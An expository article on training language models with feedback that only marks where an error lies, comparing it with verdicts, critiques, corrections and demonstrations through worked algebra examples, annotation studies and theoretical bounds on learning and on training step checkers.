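# Learning from feedback that locates errors without supplying corrections

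## Being told where an error is, and nothing more

Location-only feedback marks where a learner's work contains an error, without giving the correction or a reason. A teacher gives this kind of feedback by circling a word without writing a comment, as does someone who flags a step in an AI model's proof without knowing how to fix it. In most of the research, the learner is a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

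Suppose the learner has to solve an equation and hands in six lines:

1. 4(x − 1) − 2(x − 3) = 10
2. 4x − 4 − 2(x − 3) = 10
3. 4x − 4 − 2x − 6 = 10
4. 2x − 10 = 10
5. 2x = 20
6. x = 10

The slip is in line 3. Multiplying −2 by −3 gives +6, and the learner wrote −6. Lines 4 to 6 are perfectly good algebra on the wrong equation, and the true answer is x = 4. The learner could get any of the following back:

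| Kind of feedback | What the learner receives |
|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | "Wrong." |
| Location-only feedback | "Line 3 is wrong." |
| Critique | "Line 3 is wrong because you dropped a sign change." |
| Correction | "Line 3 should read 4x − 4 − 2x + 6 = 10." |
| Demonstration | A full model solution, ending in x = 4 |

Outcome feedback is a single verdict or score for the whole output. In mathematics, the grader usually checks only the final answer, so some solutions with wrong steps pass. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked model-written solutions step by step. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection.

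A critique describes in words what is wrong. It need not give the location ("you dropped a sign change somewhere") or the remedy, although in this example anyone who hears the reason can more or less write the new line. A correction supplies the right content for the part that was wrong. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes corrections from demonstrations by the teacher's starting point. A correction improves on the learner's own attempt, while a demonstration is not tied to any particular attempt. A learner with only the model solution still has to compare it with its own work to see where that work went wrong.

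### What a study actually supplied

Location-only feedback has different names in different fields. Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, a review of education research, lists it as "error flagging" or "location of mistakes". Kozlova (2010), writing on language teaching, treats it as indirect feedback and distinguishes underlining the error from naming only its line, which leaves the student to find the error in that line. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, rank four of the five kinds above by how hard it is to learn from each. They use "explanation" for feedback that gives only the number of the first wrong step, with no reason given for why it is wrong.

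Many studies of feedback on particular passages give the learner more than the location of the error. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, gives the example of a Portuguese sentence praising Portuguese food that was translated into English as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, the standard scheme for professional judgement of translations, the annotator marks "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. A learner with those labels knows a good deal about what to change. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) still records an error label and a severity for every marked passage. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) drops the error category, but its annotators grade each error as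 minor or major and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), workers on the question-answering task gave each marked passage an error type and also rewrote the answer to fix everything they had marked. Training used a separate reward for each error type, so any gain there combines the value of locating errors with the value of identifying their type. The paper's smaller experiment, on toxic text, comes nearer to a clean test of location alone, because it had only one kind of error and varied only whether the score came after each sentence or once at the end. Toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.081 with the sentence scores and 0.130 with the single score. However, the scores came from an automatic toxicity detector, not from people marking errors.

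In some studies, human annotators have only marked where errors are. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, had annotators highlight wrong words in translations. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark only the first step with a major mistake.

### Highlighted spans and first wrong steps

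These two studies use the two common ways of locating errors. In translation and other prose, the marker highlights a span, from a single character to a whole sentence. The marker has to decide whether there is an error and where it begins and ends, and the boundaries are often arbitrary. Kocmi and colleagues describe a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that used the verb for entering data. German splits that verb into two words at opposite ends of the clause, so one mistake needed two marks. Some errors have no span. Annotators in the study by Kreutzer and colleagues could not mark a missing word or wrong word order, and they asked for a way to do so. Kocmi and colleagues added a tag for omissions.

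Feedback on reasoning usually marks only the first wrong step, mainly because it is unclear what "correct" means for the steps after it. If the first error in an algebra solution is in line 3, line 4 can follow from line 3 and still be false for the original equation. Zheng and colleagues give this ambiguity as their reason for labelling only the earliest error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the problem by judging the whole solution up to each line instead of judging each line separately. In this example, the solution is free of error up to line 2 and contains an error up to line 3 or any later line.

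*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives two further reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It keeps the labelling work small, since a person judging a solution without an answer key has to look for a first mistake anyway. It also allows a fair comparison with outcome feedback, because both kinds of feedback give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

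The convention works badly for some newer models that reason at length, because they often go back and correct their own mistakes. If line 5 of the algebra had read "wait, that should be + 6, so 2x + 2 = 10", the work would be sound again from there on, but a rule that marks everything after line 3 as wrong would mark the correction wrong too. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore labels a later step as correct when it fixes the earlier mistake or starts a new, error-free approach, and as incorrect when it builds on the mistake. The first wrong step is still a standard target, though. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses ProcessBench to test its checker, a learned model that judges whether steps are right. The checker's answer is the first step at which the estimated probability of soundness falls below one half.

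### How a model learns from feedback

A language model's parameters are a very large set of numbers that determine how probable each next token is. Training changes these numbers, and fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a much smaller set of examples. When the feedback is a correction or a demonstration, training can simply raise the probability of each token in that text.

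Feedback such as "wrong" or "line 3 is wrong" contains no good text for a model to copy, but developers can use it for reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The reward can come from an automatic check, a person, or a reward model, which is a second model that learns to predict people's judgements. Reward models often learn from preference pairs, in which a person picks the better of two outputs. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let Me Teach You* that preferences convey little, because knowing that A is better than B doesn't tell you whether either is any good or how to improve them.

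With a single score for a whole attempt, the learner also can't tell which of the six lines lost the point. Working out which parts of an output caused its success or failure is called credit assignment. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, show this problem in group relative policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score, rescales the result, and applies the same value to every token in that attempt.

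Suppose the model tries the equation four times and succeeds once. The average is 0.25, so, before rescaling, every token of the successful attempt gets +0.75 and every token of the three failures gets −0.25. Lines 1 and 2 of the solution above lose probability even though they are correct. If the successful attempt began with the same two lines, the update pushes their probability both up and down. If all four attempts fail, every score is zero minus zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

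A mark on line 3 removes much of this problem, because the trainer can reward lines 1 and 2 and penalise only line 3 onwards. Liu and colleagues sampled 3,000 failed attempts during training and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the attempt. The trainer can do the same word by word if the wrong words are highlighted. Kreutzer and colleagues give unmarked words a positive weight and marked words a negative one, such as −0.5. An earlier scheme ignored marked words by giving them a weight of zero.

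Marks can also be used to train a checker. Uesato and colleagues converted each mark into step labels, "correct" for every step before the first major mistake and "incorrect" for the rest, so a mark on line 3 of the algebra would give two "correct" labels and four "incorrect" ones. Training on judgements of individual steps is called process supervision.

None of this gives the learner the correct term, "+ 6". A penalty on line 3 makes "− 6" less probable and spreads the lost probability over the alternatives, both right and wrong, so the learner still has to find the right line itself.

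### Noticing, finding and fixing

Different kinds of feedback require different abilities from the person giving it, and the algebra example shows how much these abilities can differ. Someone who knows only arithmetic can tell that the solution is wrong by substituting x = 10 into line 1, because the left side comes to 22 when it should be 10. This check doesn't show where the error is.

The same person can find where the error is with a bit more arithmetic. At x = 10, the left side equals 22 in lines 1 and 2 but 10 in line 3. The left sides of all three lines should be equivalent, so the error must come between lines 2 and 3. Fixing it requires the rule for multiplying out a bracket with a minus sign in front, which this person may never have learned.

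In some tasks, finding an error is hard to separate from knowing what is correct. Kozlova argues that students detect a problem only if they know the norm it breaks, which is why the teacher often has to detect it for them. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar in annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise. The annotators only had to point at errors, but they became hesitant when they were unsure how to solve the problem, and their work got slower and worse. The researchers eventually gave them reference solutions.

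Annotators who mark errors often have help. Those working for Uesato and colleagues also saw a reference solution, and those working for Lightman and colleagues saw the correct final answer. The translation studies used translation students, professional translators and bilingual speakers, many of whom could presumably have fixed what they marked. Most of these marks therefore come from people who could do the task or had part of the answer, so they are weaker evidence about non-experts, meaning people who could not produce a good output unaided.

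A judge can also reject a flawed solution without finding its error, by objecting to a step that was fine. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most tests of human and AI judges check only whether the judge reached the right verdict on a solution.

People who can find an error but not fix it matter for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. Corrections and demonstrations have to come from someone who can do the work, and fewer people can do it as models improve. If pointing to an error gives most of the benefit of correcting it, many more people could supervise, though that argument needs its own evidence. If it helps little more than a verdict of right or wrong, asking people to locate errors mostly wastes their effort.

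Which of these cases applies depends partly on how much correctly marking the error's location helps the learner beyond saying that the answer is wrong, and on whether the learner can fix the error once it knows where it is. Human students sometimes can. Shute describes an experiment by Corbett and Anderson with a programming tutor, in which students who saw their errors flagged and chose when to fix them did as well on later tests as students who had to fix each error at once, though the students who had to fix errors at once finished the exercises faster. A language model that has never produced a correct version of the faulty line may not be able to fix it.

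The marks may also be wrong. Someone might see that the solution fails but mark line 5 of the algebra as the first wrong step, when the error was a sign change dropped on an earlier line. A trainer who rewards every step before the mark will then reward that error.

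## How much a location is worth in theory

Xu and colleagues use a simplified problem to count what a learner gains from a mark that locates an error. The learner has to find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps. At each step it picks one of S options, only one of which is right, and an attempt succeeds only if every step is right. The learner can try as often as it likes and gets feedback on each attempt.

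| Feedback on each attempt | Learning complexity | Most attempts needed for six steps with ten options each |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: whether all steps are right | order of Sᴸ | 1,000,000 |
| Location: the number of the first wrong step | order of S × L | 55 |
| Correction of the first mistake | order of L | 7 |
| Demonstration of the whole chain | constant | 2 |

Xu and colleagues prove the growth rates in the middle column. The last column follows from counting attempts directly, including the final, successful one.

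### Counting the attempts

Six steps with ten options each make 10⁶ possible chains. Feedback of "wrong" rules out only the chain the learner has just tried, so in the worst case the learner must try all of them to find the right one.

If the learner hears "the first wrong step is step 1" instead, it can rule out all 100,000 chains that begin with the option it chose. After at most nine such failures, it knows the right option for step 1 and moves on to step 2, where it again fails at most nine times. Over six steps it fails at most 54 times, so it succeeds by the 55th attempt. No strategy does better in the worst case, because each mark may eliminate only one option at the earliest step still in doubt.

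A correction gives the learner the right option for the step it got wrong, so the learner fails at most once per step and succeeds by the seventh attempt. With a demonstration, the learner fails once and then copies what it was shown.

If each step has only two options, marking a step wrong is as useful as correcting it, because ruling out one option leaves the other. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the learner has to find a string of zeros and ones and is told which positions are wrong, so one attempt reveals the whole string. With six steps and ten options for each, marking every wrong step instead of only the first would cut the worst case from 55 attempts to 10, because the learner could test a new option at every wrong step at once. But someone would have to be able to judge each step independently of the earlier ones, which is often not possible in algebra.

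The figure of 55 also assumes that the right step is among the ten options. If it isn't, the learner crosses off all ten and gets stuck, however accurate the marks are. A correction would still work because it supplies the right step.

A language model has some probability p of writing the right next step, rather than a fixed list of options to choose from. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that the model doesn't remember its failed attempts, and that it keeps everything before the marked error. It then fails (1 − p)/p times per step on average, so six steps take an average of 1 + 6(1 − p)/p attempts. With only a verdict, it has to get all six steps right in a single attempt, which takes 1/p⁶ attempts on average. With corrections, the average is 1 + 6(1 − p).

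| Chance of writing the right step | Average attempts with a verdict | With the first wrong step | With a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 55 | 6.4 |
| 0.01 | 10¹² | 595 | 6.9 |
| 0 | never succeeds | never succeeds | 7 |

So a mark is worth little to a model that nearly always gets the step right. Its advantage over a verdict is greatest on long problems where the model is often wrong. As p falls further, the mark remains far more useful than the verdict but becomes less and less useful compared with the correction.

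### The measure behind the ranking

Xu and colleagues use a measure they call the transfer eluder dimension rather than counting attempts. The learner considers a set of hypotheses, each pairing a complete candidate solution with a way of judging attempts. An attempt could still be informative if two hypotheses fit all the feedback so far but predict clearly different rewards for it. The dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of attempts in which each is still informative after the ones before it. An older measure, the eluder dimension, uses rewards both as the evidence and as the thing to be predicted, whereas here the learner predicts rewards from feedback.

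When feedback marks the first wrong step, a second attempt that fails at the same step with the same option adds no information. There are therefore at most S informative failures per step, plus the right chain, so the dimension is at most S × L + 1. In the six-step example this bound is 61, slightly above the direct count.

The theory makes three assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, and the learner can work out what reward each hypothesis would give an attempt.
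- The learner can tell whether a hypothesis fits the feedback it received.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

Under these assumptions, Xu and colleagues give an algorithm that discards hypotheses that don't fit the feedback and tries the attempt that looks most promising under those that remain. They bound its regret, the total reward it loses compared with making the best attempt every time. The bound grows with the square root of the dimension, and the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. They also prove that if feedback lets the learner tell different rewards apart, the dimension of learning from it is no larger than that of learning from the reward alone. An accurate mark meets this condition because it includes the verdict.

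The dimension gives only an upper limit on difficulty. Xu and colleagues point out that it can be infinite even when the feedback names the best action and learning is therefore trivial. They also say that nobody can estimate the dimension directly when the learner is a language model. Their experiments, on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, compared strategies for using feedback rather than kinds of feedback, so only the mathematics supports the ranking.

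### The price of hearing only "wrong"

In the hidden chain, the learner attempts one problem repeatedly. Research on classification studies a similar question for a learner that has to find a rule and apply it to new examples. The learner sees an example, predicts one of k labels, and is then told either the right label or only whether its prediction was right. The second kind of feedback is called bandit feedback. Each example involves only one decision, so being told that a prediction is wrong also locates the error. Comparing the two kinds of feedback therefore shows what a correction adds when the learner already knows where the error is.

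If each example can have any of k labels, there is no rule to learn. A learner makes at most one mistake per example if it is told the right label, and up to k − 1 if it is told only that its answer was wrong. The hidden chain is the same problem with six examples and ten labels, so a learner can fail up to 54 times with marks and six times with corrections.

When rules connect the examples, it is harder to work out how many more mistakes a learner makes if it hears only "wrong" instead of the correct label. In 1999 Auer and Long proved that the worst-case number of mistakes grows by at most a factor of order k log k, where k is the number of labels. Daniely and Halbertal (2018), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, showed that this factor is at most 8k log k for any set of candidate rules and at least (k − 1)/2 for some sets. Long showed in 2020 that,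 for large k, the worst factor for a learner that makes no random choices approaches k ln k, which would be about 23 for ten labels.

That limit applies to rules that are hard to learn even with corrections. If the learner would make at most one mistake when told the right labels, the worst case with bandit feedback is exactly k − 1 mistakes. *Bounds on the price of feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (Geneson and Tang, 2024) showed that if the learner would make at most two mistakes when told the right labels, the worst case with bandit feedback is of order k ln k.

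The proof of the upper limit shows where this factor comes from. It starts with an algorithm that learns from correct labels and makes at most M mistakes. The bandit learner runs many weighted copies of this algorithm and predicts the label with the most total weight. When the prediction is wrong, each copy that voted for it splits into up to k − 1 new copies. Each new copy assumes a different remaining label was correct and gets a small fraction α of the old copy's weight. One of these assumptions is true, so one copy always has a fully correct history. That copy has split at most M times, so its weight never falls below αᴹ.

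The winning label had at least 1/k of the total weight, and each mistake removes nearly all of that weight. The total starts at 1 and can't fall below the weight of the copy with the correct history, so the number of mistakes is finite. Setting α to about 1/(k ln k) limits it to roughly M × k ln k.

A learner that makes some of its choices at random can do better than a deterministic one. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, proved that such a learner needs to make at most on the order of k times as many mistakes as a learner that is told the correct labels, where k is the number of labels. They also proved that for some sets of rules no learner can improve on that order. With two labels there are no extra mistakes, since "wrong" reveals that the other label is correct.

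All of these results assume that one of the candidate rules is perfect. Without that assumption, researchers measure regret against the best candidate rule. Earlier algorithms had a regret of about √(kT) over T predictions, compared with about √T for a learner that hears the right labels, so bandit feedback seemed to increase regret by a factor of √k. In *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) observed that the existing proof that this increase was unavoidable required examples with many right labels. For examples with one right label and a set of N candidate rules, they proved that the best possible regret is about the smaller of N + √T and √(kT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

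Suppose there are 10,000 labels and a million predictions. With correct labels, the regret is about 1,000. With bandit feedback and 1,000 candidate rules, it is about 2,000, and the extra 1,000 doesn't grow with further predictions. With more than 100,000 candidate rules, the regret reaches 100,000, the full hundredfold increase over learning from correct labels. A large neural network can represent far more rules than that. Counting rules is a crude way to describe what a network learns, though, and Erez and colleagues leave open whether a finer measure would give better limits.

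Geneson and Tang also study a learner that makes r predictions in a row and then receives a single verdict on all of them, which is outcome feedback on a chain. With k possible labels, this multiplies the number of mistakes by about kʳ ln k in the worst case, which is more than two million for six predictions with ten labels. So mistakes can still grow exponentially with the length of the chain even when the learner can generalise from one example to the next.

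But the learner needs far fewer verdicts if the rule is simple. When M is no larger than r, the worst case is of order kᴹ. If two corrections would be enough to learn the rule behind all six predictions, the learner needs roughly 10² verdicts rather than 10⁶, though the constant factor also depends on r and M.

### Correcting one part out of many

A person looking at a long output may see several errors and respond to only one. In *Learning from partial correction*, Dasgupta and Luby (2017) model an expert who sees c parts of the learner's output and either accepts them all or corrects one that is wrong. For example, a biologist looks at a proposed family tree of six species and says that dolphins and whales belong in a group without zebras. Each part is the tree's grouping of three species, and six species contain 20 sets of three, so c is 20. The expert supplies a correction, whereas a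 mark only locates the error, but the learner can't assume that the parts the expert left alone are right.

Dasgupta and Luby prove that a learner with N hypotheses needs on the order of (c/ε) × log N rounds to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of outputs. This holds even if the expert always picks the least helpful error.

Within that limit, the choice of error matters a great deal. Suppose the learner has to sort numbers between 0 and 1, all of which belong in class A, but at first puts only those above some high cutoff in that class. If the expert corrects the largest misplaced number, which is the most glaring error, the learner lowers its cutoff only to that number. Correcting the smallest would fix all the other errors as well. If the expert sees the same c evenly spaced numbers each round and always corrects the most glaring error, the learner needs c/2 rounds to bring its error rate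 down to one half. With corrections of randomly chosen numbers, it would need only a few rounds, however large c is. The expert's choice can make learning up to about c times faster or slower.

Dasgupta and Luby also note that the expert can choose whichever error is easiest to recognise, although they don't measure how much effort this saves. This choice could help a non-expert, who may be able to judge only a few of the parts. Their theorem doesn't cover a non-expert who can mark a wrong part but not correct it. The classification results suggest that the missing correction might introduce a further factor of up to roughly the number of values each part can take.

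### When a single score is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, if the data has good enough coverage, outcome feedback is statistically no harder to learn from than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. This seems to be the opposite of what Xu and colleagues conclude.

The learner has to work out how to act from a fixed collection of past attempts, each with H steps, and cannot make new ones. Under process supervision it sees a reward for every step, while under outcome supervision it sees only the sum of those rewards. To estimate the step rewards from the sums, the learner finds the values whose sums best match the totals it saw, then uses these estimates as if someone had labelled the steps. Similarly, you can work out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals,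 as long as the items appear in enough different combinations.

If one step is valued too highly and another too low, the errors can cancel out in an attempt's total. Jia and colleagues prove that such errors are limited when many attempts pass through the same situations. Those attempts join different beginnings to different endings, so a bad split of value between steps would make some of the totals wrong.

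Coverage describes how well the past attempts represent the behaviour the learner might adopt. For every step in every situation, Jia and colleagues divide how often the new behaviour would take that step by how often the old behaviour did. The largest of these ratios is the step-level coverage ratio, and the data needed grows in proportion to it. A stricter measure compares whole attempts instead of single steps and can be exponentially larger.

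Suppose past attempts at the six-step chain picked their options at random. The right option for any one step appears in one attempt in ten, so the step-level ratio is 10. The fully correct chain appears once in a million attempts, so the ratio for whole attempts is 1,000,000. If the score counts how many of the six steps were right, the step-level ratio applies and the totals are enough to learn from.

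If the score is only pass or fail, however, the value of the last step depends on whether the first five were right. The learner then has to treat each beginning as a separate situation, so the step-level ratio is also 1,000,000. Xu and colleagues analyse this case, so the two results don't conflict. The theorem of Jia and colleagues still contains the exponential factor, inside the coverage ratio.

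Language models are usually in this harder position, because the situation in which a model writes its next token is the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a method for training on preference pairs, that step-level coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts if each token counts as a step. Their guarantee is more useful for tasks such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same situation.

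Marks reduce the attempts needed from a million to 55 only if the learner can keep the correct opening steps and try again from there. In a fixed collection of random attempts, only one in 100,000 gets the first five steps right, so marks on step 6 would be extremely rare.

A learner that can restart from the middle of an attempt can also use outcomes to locate errors. It completes the work many times from just before a step and again from just after it. If the success rate drops, the step was probably a bad one. Jia and colleagues prove that this change in expected reward, called the advantage, is a sound reward for the step, because maximising it leads to the same best behaviour as maximising the true rewards. The expected reward after the step can mislead when used alone. In one case they construct, a learner trained on it scores at least a third of a point below the best possible score.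 The method also needs a learner that succeeds fairly often. In the hidden chain, random completions after a right first step succeed only once in 100,000 tries.

Two papers from 2026 try to quantify the remaining gap exactly. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that, for a fixed collection of attempts with suitable coverage, seeing only totals multiplies the data needed by the number of steps. Ignoring constants, a six-step task would need six times as much data.

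The other figure is less well supported. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) states that a checker for chains of n steps needs n/ln n times as many examples when it learns from outcomes instead of step labels, which would be about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. But this ratio does not follow from the theorem's two bounds on error. With T examples, the error from step labels is at most a constant times n ln(T/n)/T, and the error from outcomes is at least the same constant times n ln(T)/T. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the second expression is only about 1.5 times the first. Guo also reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on a set of mathematics problems, but one measurement can't establish how the ratio grows with n. The n/ln n ratio is therefore not a safe basis for estimating what step labels are worth.

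### What the models leave out

Most of these results assume that the feedback is true. In the hidden chain, if the marker flags step 1 when the real error is in step 2, the learner rules out the right option for step 1 and never succeeds unless it reconsiders that option. Other methods tolerate false feedback better. Geneson and Tang prove that in classification each false verdict adds at most about k ln k mistakes in the worst case, and for some sets of rules at least about k/2.

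Xu and colleagues' analysis allows for occasional misreadings of the feedback that average out. But a systematic error of size Δ can add a loss of order √Δ on every attempt, and more feedback of the same kind doesn't remove that loss. A marker who misjudges the same kind of step every time would probably cause such a loss.

The hidden chain also makes outcome feedback look worse than it is, because the chain has only one solution and most real problems have several. Suppose three of the ten options are acceptable at every step, in any combination. A learner guessing at random then needs about 1,370 attempts on average with a verdict and 15 with marks. Marks still help a lot, but their advantage falls from about 18,000-fold to about 90-fold. Having several solutions also makes marking harder, because a marker with one solution in mind may flag a step that correctly begins another.

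Finally, finding the hidden chain for one problem teaches a learner nothing about the next, and training a model is only worthwhile if feedback on some problems improves its work on others. The classification results allow for this, but only for rules that assign labels. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) studies learning a rule for multi-step reasoning from worked examples that show every step as well as the answer. A learner that sees only the correct answers, without the steps, needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε to bring its rate of wrong answers down to ε. If it also sees the steps, the number is instead inversely proportional to a measure of how easily the steps expose a wrong rule.

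Suppose every rule the learner must eliminate gives the wrong answer on about 1% of problems but produces different steps from the right rule on half of them. A learner that sees the steps can then eliminate these rules with about 70 times fewer examples than one that sees only final answers. Altabaa and colleagues prove this for complete, correct solutions. A mark on the learner's own faulty solution also shows where its rule went wrong, but not what the right rule would have produced at that step.

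## Learning a checker from located errors

Training a checker on marked solutions can make the marks useful for new problems. People mark the first wrong step in each solution, and the checker learns to predict where the marks go. When a model later works on a new problem, the checker judges each step the model proposes, and the model tries again whenever the checker rejects one. The right steps come from the model, so nobody has to write a correction.

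### How many marks a checker needs

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out how many marked solutions are enough to learn a checker. The learner starts with a set of candidate checkers, one of which is assumed to be perfect. It sees solutions drawn at random from a single source, such as one model's answers to algebra problems. Each solution is labeled with the number of its first wrong step, or as correct if every step is right. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels.

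Suppose a candidate checker misjudges at least a fraction ε of solutions, either by missing an error or by putting it in the wrong place. The probability that it agrees with the labels on m random solutions is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. With |H| candidates, the probability that any such checker agrees with all m labels is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than δ once m reaches (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)). With a million candidates, about 1,840 labeled solutions make it 99% certain that the chosen checker misjudges at most 1% of solutions. A thousand times as many candidates would require only about 690 more labeled solutions.

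This guarantee holds only for solutions from the source the checker learned from. If the checker rejects a model's third step, the model writes a different one, and the new solution no longer comes from that source. The model also keeps trying until a step passes, which gives it many chances to write a bad step that the checker accepts.

Balcan and colleagues therefore also study a stricter goal, which is a checker that rejects every faulty solution to most problems, wherever the solution came from. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and an expert supplies all of them, the number of training problems needed again grows with the logarithm of |H|. If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random for each problem, the number needed can be proportional to |H|. Both versions require someone who can solve the problems, so they don't help a non-expert.

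### Accepting bad steps and rejecting good ones

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, return to learning from marks but no longer assume that solutions come from a fixed source. Solutions arrive one at a time in any order and may depend on the checker's earlier verdicts. The checker predicts the first wrong step in each solution, then an oracle, an idealised judge that is always right, reveals the true one.

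The checker can be wrong in two ways. It makes a soundness error when it accepts a bad step, and so places the first error too late or finds none. It makes a completeness error when it rejects a good step, and so places the first error too early. If the first wrong step is line 3, answering "line 5" is a soundness error and answering "line 2" is a completeness error.

If both kinds are allowed, the checker can accept a step whenever most of the remaining candidates accept it. After each error, it discards every candidate that was wrong, which is at least half of them because the verdict followed the majority. The perfect candidate is never discarded, so the checker makes at most log₂|H| errors, or 19 for a million candidates.

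A checker that must never accept a bad step has to reject any step that even one remaining candidate rejects, instead of following the majority. A wrong rejection may eliminate only that one candidate, so the checker can make up to |H| − 1 errors. Suppose exactly one of a million possible solutions is wrong, and each candidate rejects a different one. The checker may wrongly reject 999,999 solutions before identifying the bad one. If it were allowed a single soundness error, it could accept everything until the bad solution came up and make only that one error.

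Balcan and colleagues calculate how the limit changes with the number of soundness errors allowed. For any set of a million candidates, their formula gives these limits:

| Soundness errors allowed | Most errors of both kinds together |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| No limit | 19 |

For some tasks, requiring perfect soundness doesn't increase the number of errors a checker may make while learning. In a river-crossing puzzle, a checker learning the rules can keep a list of moves known to be legal and reject all others. When it wrongly rejects a move, it adds that move to the list. With 20 possible moves there are about a million possible sets of rules, but the checker makes at most 20 errors and never accepts an illegal move.

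### Filtering a weak generator

The second half of *Verify to Amplify* uses the checker to improve a generator, the model that proposes the steps. The main condition is that the generator proposes a correct next step with probability at least α whenever all the steps so far are correct. This is a weak requirement. If α is 0.2 and a solution has ten steps, the generator's chance of getting all ten right unaided can be as low as 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million.

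With a perfect checker, the system can throw away each bad proposal and ask for another. The chance that 31 proposals for one step are all bad is 0.8³¹, or about 0.1%, so with up to 31 proposals per step, the system completes all ten steps at least 99% of the time. It needs about five proposals per step on average, or 50 for the whole solution. As with marks on the hidden chain, it needs fewer proposals because it keeps the correct steps.

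The checker starts out untrained, however, and has to learn while it filters. Balcan and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Give the generator a training problem and ask for a first step. If the current checker rejects the proposal, ask again, up to a fixed limit.
2. When the checker accepts a step, keep it and ask for the next. Stop when the solution is complete or the tries at some step run out.
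3. Ask the oracle to review the result. For a complete solution, the oracle marks the first wrong step, if there is one. If the tries ran out, it finds the first verdict the checker got wrong, if any.
4. Update the checker on that error and move to the next problem. Every update creates a new version of the checker.
5. Test all the versions on a second set of problems, again with the oracle's labels, and choose one that rarely makes either kind of error.
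6. Use that version on new problems without the oracle. If the tries run out, answer "I don't know".

Their theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the finished system rarely gives a wrong solution. How rarely depends on the checker's soundness errors, and if the checker makes none, no wrong solution gets through. The system answers "I don't know" mainly on problems where the generator doesn't meet the α condition. The checker's errors and bad luck cause a few more of these answers.

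In one example, the majority-vote checker has a million candidates and the generator meets the condition on 90% of problems. The theorem then requires about 6,100 problems in steps 1 to 4, plus more for the tests in step 5, to keep wrong solutions to 2.5% and "I don't know" answers to 16%. The formula for the retry limit gives 35 tries per step, slightly more than the direct count of 31, so the oracle may have to judge 350 proposals on one problem. The checker changes at most 19 times, and most of the labelling effort goes into finding the few errors that cause those changes.

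The condition can also hold for a group of generators if at least one of them is good enough at each step. One model might handle the calculus in a problem and another the geometry. In practice, though, models often fail on the same problems. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solved each of a set of competition mathematics problems.

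Iyengar also found that Llama solved these problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The estimate from the measured success rates was only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. These figures don't show whether a checker could help with those 44. A model with a 20% chance of getting each of ten steps right would almost never solve a problem unaided, but would solve it with a good checker. No checker can help if there is a step the model never gets right.

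### What an imperfect checker does to the example

The two kinds of error have very different effects on the ten-step example. If the checker rejects half of all good steps at random, the generator needs up to 66 tries per step instead of 31, but the system still succeeds 99% of the time.

Now suppose the checker accepts every good step and also a small share of bad ones. The generator proposes four bad steps for every good one, so even rare soundness errors add up:

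| Share of bad steps accepted | Finished solutions with all ten steps correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 5% | 16% |

More tries don't improve these figures, because the system stops at the first step the checker accepts. Iyengar proves a similar limit for checkers that judge whole answers. If the system submits an accepted answer chosen at random, its success rate on any given problem levels off at the proportion of accepted answers that are correct, however many answers the model writes.

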